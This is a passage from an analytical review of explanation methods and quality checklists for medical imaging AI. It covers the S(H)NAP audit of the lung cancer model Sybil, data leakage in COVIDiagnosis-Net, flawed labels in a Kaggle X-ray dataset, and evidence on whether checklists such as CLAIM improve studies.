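### Biecek's later position

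In 2021, Biecek and the Warsaw team wanted explanations both to give physicians confidence and to help developers find flaws. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) separates these aims. BLUE explanations serve users such as patients, and concern responsibility, law, trust and ethics. RED explanations help developers and auditors research, explore and debug a model, so they may be complicated as long as they are faithful to it. The colours allude to computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Biecek and Samek argue that researchers have neglected RED explanations.

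They also list beliefs about explanations that they consider mistaken. One is that a "true" explanation exists, such as an expert's outline of a tumour, and that the best method is the one that comes closest to it. A mismatch may instead reveal a flawed model, which a developer needs to know about. A low score on the overlap measure that the Warsaw team proposed is therefore a reason to investigate, and a high score doesn't establish that either the method or the model is sound.

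The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Biecek and Samek answer that this criticism applies to explanations used to justify a model, not to those used to question it. Their answer is incomplete, because an inaccurate explanation can mislead a developer as easily as a patient. They do recommend using several complementary methods, and in *Model Science* (2025) they treat verification and control as separate work alongside explanation.

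### Changing the scan: the S(H)NAP audit

A stronger test is to change the suspected feature and see whether the model's output changes, as the University of Washington researchers did when they swapped text markers. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a network that estimates a person's six-year risk of lung cancer from one CT scan. Biecek is the last author, and the co-authors include Bombiński and Szatkowski, the radiologists from the Warsaw review.

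Their framework, S(H)NAP, has two parts. In the first, SHNAP, an image generator replaces nodules (small lumps that may be cancerous) with synthetic healthy tissue. The researchers run Sybil on every combination of kept and removed nodules, then split its output into a background term, an effect for each nodule and an effect for each pair. In an invented example, the log odds of cancer are −2.0 with both nodules removed, −1.0 with only nodule A, −1.8 with only nodule B, and −0.5 with both. Then A adds 1.0, B adds 0.2, and having both adds another 0.3.

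This works only if the synthetic tissue looks real. Two radiologists tried to tell 20 synthetic pieces from 20 real ones and were right 57% of the time. That is not statistically different from guessing, though such a small test could miss a modest ability to spot them. The split into separate effects also reproduced Sybil's output almost perfectly for most scans, but a perfect fit is guaranteed for a scan with one nodule, and for a scan with two once the pair has its own term.

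Sobieski and colleagues then tested regions beyond the nodules, using Sybil's internal attention maps to choose influential ones and replacing those with synthetic content. In one patient without cancer, two ECG electrodes on the chest accounted for half the predicted risk. In another scan, the dominant region contained what looked like metal snaps from a hospital gown. Replacing random parts of the lungs had almost no effect. Replacing the electrodes showed that they had raised the predicted risk, whereas the attention map had only helped the researchers find them.

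The model correctly predicted high risk for one patient with cancer, but nearly all of the predicted risk came from the background and almost none from the nodules. An ordinary accuracy test would still have counted the prediction as a success.

In the second part, SNAP, the researchers inserted 20 different nodules into 12 patients' scans, at about 900 positions for each pairing, or roughly 200,000 insertions in all. Sybil responded more strongly to nodules in the upper lobes, which agrees with established clinical risk models. But its response to malignant nodules weakened towards the outer edge of the lungs, where adenocarcinoma, the most common lung cancer, usually arises. Distance from the edge explained only 7% of the variation in the response, but 46% once the researchers allowed the effect to differ between nodules. They suspect that this radial bias comes from the network padding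 the borders of its input with zeros, but have not confirmed it.

Sobieski and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a deployed model to rely on objects such as electrodes. They do not estimate how often this reliance would change a patient's care, and Sybil has performed well in many clinical validation studies. A hospital deciding whether to use Sybil would need that estimate as well as examples of the reliance.

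## What does the checklist ask, and would following it be enough?

The Warsaw team turned the faults they had found into 22 yes-or-no questions, ten marked for a radiologist and twelve for a developer. The table paraphrases each question and gives the good answer.

| Stage | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Are the images and their accompanying details good enough for diagnosis? | Yes |
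| Data | Did the researchers reject poor images, such as blurred or very dark ones? | Yes |
| Data | Does the collection have a balance of sexes and ages? | Yes |
| Data | Does it contain only one type of image, X-ray or CT? | Yes |
| Data | Do the CT images use a grey scale that shows the lungs? | Yes |
| Data | Do labels distinguish children from adults? | Yes |
| Data | Is every image in the right disease class? | Yes |
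| Data | Does every X-ray have its projection, AP or PA, on record? | Yes |
| Preprocessing | Do the researchers describe how they prepared the images? | Yes |
| Preprocessing | Did they remove artefacts such as captions? | Yes |
| Augmentation | Do the altered images still show the whole of the lungs? | Yes |
| Augmentation | Can one still see the lung structures after changes in brightness or contrast? | Yes |
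| Augmentation | Are all the alterations sensible? | Yes |
| Transfer learning | Do the researchers describe the procedure? | Yes |
| Transfer learning | Is it appropriate for the task? | Yes |
| Performance | Do they report at least a few of the recommended metrics? | Yes |
| Performance | Did they test the model on a different database? | Yes |
| Explanations | Does the segmentation mistake other structures, such as bowel, for lung? | No |
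| Explanations | Do the explanations highlight artefacts, such as cables or text markers? | No |
| Explanations | Do the highlights lie in the right part of the body? | Yes |
| Explanations | Do they agree with radiologists' opinions? | Yes |
| Explanations | Do they mark the lesions accurately? | Yes |

The eight data questions apply to a collection of images, and the other fourteen apply to a model. The team answered the data questions for public collections and the model questions for the 12 studies that had been published in journals.

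### Preprocessing, augmentation and transfer learning

Preprocessing is whatever researchers do to the images before training, such as resizing them or evening out the contrast. Hryniewska and colleagues found no description of it in 9 of the 25 studies. Without a description, other researchers cannot repeat the work or know whether the images still contained captions that the network could use as a shortcut. However, the review's table of checklist answers gives four of those nine studies a "yes" for describing their preprocessing. If the people who wrote the question answered it inconsistently, other users will probably disagree about it too.

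Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, for example rotated ones, so that the network depends less on the exact position of the chest. The team objects that some alterations produce chests that hardly ever occur. Flipping an X-ray from left to right makes the heart appear on the right side of the body, as in the rare condition dextrocardia. Cropping can cut off part of a lung, along with any lesion in it, while the copy keeps the label "COVID-19".

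In transfer learning, researchers start from a network already trained on other images instead of from random weights. In 12 of the 25 studies, that network had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The team considers this inappropriate for chest images. The objection is reasonable because an X-ray is grey and its signs of disease can be faint, while a photograph usually shows a distinct object in colour. But a few hundred COVID-19 images are very few for training a network from random weights, and a network trained on photographs has already learned to detect edges and textures.

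Starting from an already trained network was common in COVID-19 imaging at the time. *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, a 2021 review, found that almost all of the more mature models were pretrained on ImageNet or open clinical collections. The method's popularity is weak evidence that it works.

A Japanese system provides better evidence. For *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*, Okada, Umemura and colleagues (2024) collected 2.4 million CT images from 5,156 patients at 12 emergency centres. They started from ImageNet weights and used random flips, both of which would get a "no" on the Warsaw checklist. Their system still reached an AUC of 0.958 for single images and 0.953 for whole scans on an external test set of 406 patients, and four hospitals have installed it.

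These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers left out COVID-19 patients whose scans showed no significant signs of the disease. They also did not train a second model without ImageNet, so nobody knows whether it would have done better. With so much data, the starting weights may not have mattered much. Still, a rule that rejects this system for its starting weights is too strict. A better question would be whether the researchers had compared ImageNet weights with weights from a network trained on medical images.

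### A worked example: COVIDiagnosis-Net

Ucar and Korkmaz (2020), in *COVIDiagnosis-Net*, trained a network to classify X-rays as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. They used SqueezeNet, a design that takes up less than 5 MB and could run on a mobile device. They reported an accuracy of 98.3% overall and 100% for COVID-19. Their paper is one of the 12 journal articles, so it has a column in the team's table of answers.

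Only 76 of their 5,949 images showed COVID-19. The review gives the class balance as 0.04, which matches 76 divided by 1,983, the number of images each of the three classes would have if they were equal in size. The checklist's question about balance concerns sex and age, so it does not cover imbalance between classes.

The study gets a "yes" for its metrics, as do all the other journal articles. Ucar and Korkmaz report six, including accuracy, specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly classifies as negative) and F1. The study gets a "no" for transfer learning because SqueezeNet had been trained on ImageNet. It also fails on external testing because the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

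The "no" for sensible augmentation is harder to understand. According to *Application of Machine Learning in Diagnosis of COVID-19*, a review that lists each study's methods, Ucar and Korkmaz added noise, slanted the images and made them brighter or darker. They did not flip the images, so the stated objection to flips by Biecek's team does not apply. The team may have thought that a slanted chest looked unnatural, but a developer could not tell from the answer which alteration to drop.

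None of the 22 questions covers the most serious fault. Ucar and Korkmaz made the altered copies before randomly dividing the images into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets. Copies of one X-ray could therefore end up in both the training and test sets, which is a form of data leakage.

Suppose each COVID-19 image had five versions. For any version in the test set, the chance that none of the other four was in the training set would be about 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, so nearly every COVID-19 test image would have a labelled near-copy in the training set. Bringing 76 images close to the size of the other classes takes far more than five versions of each, so overlap is almost certain.

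Ucar and Korkmaz nonetheless describe their test set as independent. Before augmentation, the network had recognised 7 out of 10 COVID-19 cases (70%). They credit the larger and better balanced training set for the rise to 100%. Some of the gain may be real, but leakage could explain it just as well, and their experiment cannot separate the two. If they had divided the images first and augmented only the training set, the same test would have been informative.

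The data questions are also hard to answer for this study. Ucar and Korkmaz call one of their sources a Kaggle pneumonia collection but cite a dataset on a different site, Mendeley Data. The Warsaw team list these as two collections and answer the questions differently for each.

### Faults that the questions miss

Adding up the yeses does not give a usable score, because for two of the explanation questions a "yes" means a fault. A study whose segmentation includes bowel and whose heat maps highlight cables would score two points more than an otherwise identical study without these faults. Rewording the two questions would fix this, but a missing caption check would still count as much as a missing external test. Some questions also do not apply to every study, such as the one on CT grey scales when all the images are X-rays.

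The question about metrics doesn't distinguish between the 12 journal articles, since all of them pass it. It is too easy because an article can pass with unreliable results. COVIDiagnosis-Net, for example, reports six metrics, all calculated on a test set with data leakage.

Another weakness is that the checklist judges each collection separately. The Guangzhou X-rays pass the question on age labels because they are all labelled as children's. Age becomes a shortcut only when a researcher uses them as the healthy group alongside adults with COVID-19. The label helps a developer notice the problem, but the developer also needs to check whether the classes differ in age, source or projection once the collections are combined.

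The checklist has no question about whether all of a patient's images are in the same set, or whether the combined collections contain duplicates. Checking for duplicates matters for external testing too, because a renamed copy of a training collection could be mistaken for a "different database".

The performance questions also don't cover calibration, which is how well a model's scores match real frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.8 have the disease. The network that Chapagai and colleagues tested would satisfy both questions, even though it missed nearly all the Stanford patients with fluid in their lungs.

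Finally, the checklist has no questions about the model's clinical use. A developer can complete it without saying which patients the model is for, what a doctor should do with its output, or whether the model adds anything to a laboratory test.

### The follow-up on a Kaggle competition

Some of the same researchers soon examined a collection of images that avoided several of the faults in the COVID-19 data. *Prevention is better than cure* (Hryniewska, Czarnecki and colleagues, including Bombiński and Biecek, 2023) studies the images for a competition on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model. The researchers wrote the paper while more than 1,300 teams were still competing for $50,000 in prizes, but they didn't post it until May 2023.

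The collection had 18,000 chest X-rays in DICOM format, all in the PA projection. Three radiologists had examined each of the 15,000 training images and drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. As described, this is close to what the Warsaw checklist recommends.

The problems lay in how the 17 radiologists had worked. Three of them made 95% of all the findings, and they agreed fully on only 46% of their images. Seven others always agreed with one another, but they had found almost nothing, so their agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy. The research team's own radiologist checked ten "no finding" images from each of the 17 and found a missed abnormality in 32 of the 170 checks, including a case of dextrocardia.

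The radiologists all had at least eight years of experience, and the researchers suspect that unclear instructions caused their disagreements. The label "lung opacity" overlapped with six others. Some radiologists drew one box around several lesions, while others boxed each lesion separately. They also disagreed on whether to mark an enlarged aorta, the body's main artery, in an older patient for whom it might be normal.

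DICOM did not guarantee good records either. Only 25% of the images had a valid age between 1 and 99, and some records listed the patient's age as 238. The organisers had meant to exclude children, but 107 remained. In 17% of the images, the grey scale was inverted, so software that ignored this setting would show black as white.

The researchers then trained a model to find the abnormalities and compared its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, across age groups. For aortic enlargement, precision was 0.74 in patients aged 50 or over and 0.13 in younger patients.

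The researchers present this as a fairness problem, but precision also depends on how common a condition is. Suppose a model detects 80% of enlarged aortas and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones in both age groups. If 15% of older patients have the condition, its precision for them is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.0425), or 0.74. If 1% of younger patients have it, the precision is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.0495), or 0.14. Rarity alone could produce nearly the whole gap. A doctor still needs to know that most alarms in younger patients are false, but retraining the model on fairer data might not change that.

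Following the checklist would have revealed some of these problems. A radiologist who asked whether every image was in the right class would have found the missed abnormalities, and a developer would have noticed the missing ages. The checklist has no questions about how many people labelled the images, what instructions they had or how often they agreed, and none about results by age or sex. Even the follow-up cites the checklist only for the differences between children's and adults' anatomy, and does not go through its 22 questions.

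### Other checklists

The best-known alternative is CLAIM, first published in 2020. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) present an updated version with 44 items in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts independently rate each proposed item, see the group's results and rate again. Seventy-two people, including physicians, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians, completed both rounds. The Warsaw team instead started from mistakes in real studies, which made their questions more concrete but limited the questions to mistakes the team had noticed.

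CLAIM is a reporting guideline, so it lists what authors should describe in a paper. It covers several things missing from the Warsaw list, including the level at which the data sets are separated (such as image or patient), statistical uncertainty, an analysis of the model's errors, and the model's intended clinical role. But researchers can satisfy the item on data separation by stating that they split their data by image, even if that put images from the same patient in both the training and test sets. The Warsaw questions are more often about whether the researchers made a good choice. A developer would benefit from using both CLAIM and the Warsaw list.

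In *Checklist for Reproducibility of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Moassefi, Singh and colleagues (2024) offer 26 items meant to let others repeat a study. They also used the Delphi method, with 11 experts, and required at least nine to support an item. The list includes whether researchers grouped images by patient when splitting the data, and how the model performs in subgroups defined by traits such as age and sex. Both would have been useful additions to the Warsaw checklist.

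In June 2025, a subcommittee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine published *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers*. It covers image classification and is mainly for journal reviewers. Reviewers can demand changes before publication, but by then the researchers have collected their data. The Warsaw questions are more useful at the start, when a developer can still choose different images.

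### Do checklists improve studies?

The best available evidence concerns CLAIM. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined data from earlier reviews, covering 421 studies. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. This percentage was higher in studies published after CLAIM than in those before it (P = 0.004), but the number of reported items was not clearly higher (P = 0.153). Neither measure rose with publication year after 2020.

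If CLAIM had been changing researchers' habits, adherence would probably keep rising as more of them learned about it. The difference between the earlier and later studies may have other causes, such as stricter journals. More than half of the studies still did not report items such as how the researchers chose the sample size, how uncertain the results were and which cases the model got wrong. Studies also became less likely over the years to report the model's intended use. These findings cover only what researchers reported, so they cannot show whether the models improved.

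Okada and colleagues followed the CLAIM checklist when building their system, and added three items on running the finished model, such as its speed and memory use. They credit this strict procedure for their results. The case is encouraging, but the team also had millions of images and radiologists to label them, and no comparison group worked without a checklist.

Checklist scores can change when the same paper is rated again. Cerdá-Alberich, Solana and colleagues (2023), in *MAIC–10 brief quality checklist for publications using artificial intelligence and medical images*, rated ten papers twice, four months apart. In 95% of cases, two ratings of the same paper would be expected to differ by up to 22 percentage points with CLAIM and up to 12 with their own ten-item checklist. The sample was small and the researchers were testing their own checklist, but a short list is plausibly easier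 to apply consistently.

There is little sign that anyone outside the Warsaw team has used their checklist or the GitHub repository linked in the review. Cerdá-Alberich and colleagues searched for checklists published from 2017 to 2021 and found six, but not the Warsaw one. They may have missed it because their search terms included "AI" and "imaging", and its title contains neither. Moassefi and colleagues do not name it among the lists they drew on, and Okada and colleagues do not cite it, although they were building a COVID-19 model from CT scans. Developers may have used it privately, since a checklist for planning a model is mentioned in print less often than one for writing a paper.

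Some researchers still follow the practices the checklist was meant to change. One study that Fahad and colleagues reviewed reports 99% accuracy for COVID-19 on a later version of the COVIDx X-ray collection. It includes heat maps from several methods but no test in an outside hospital.
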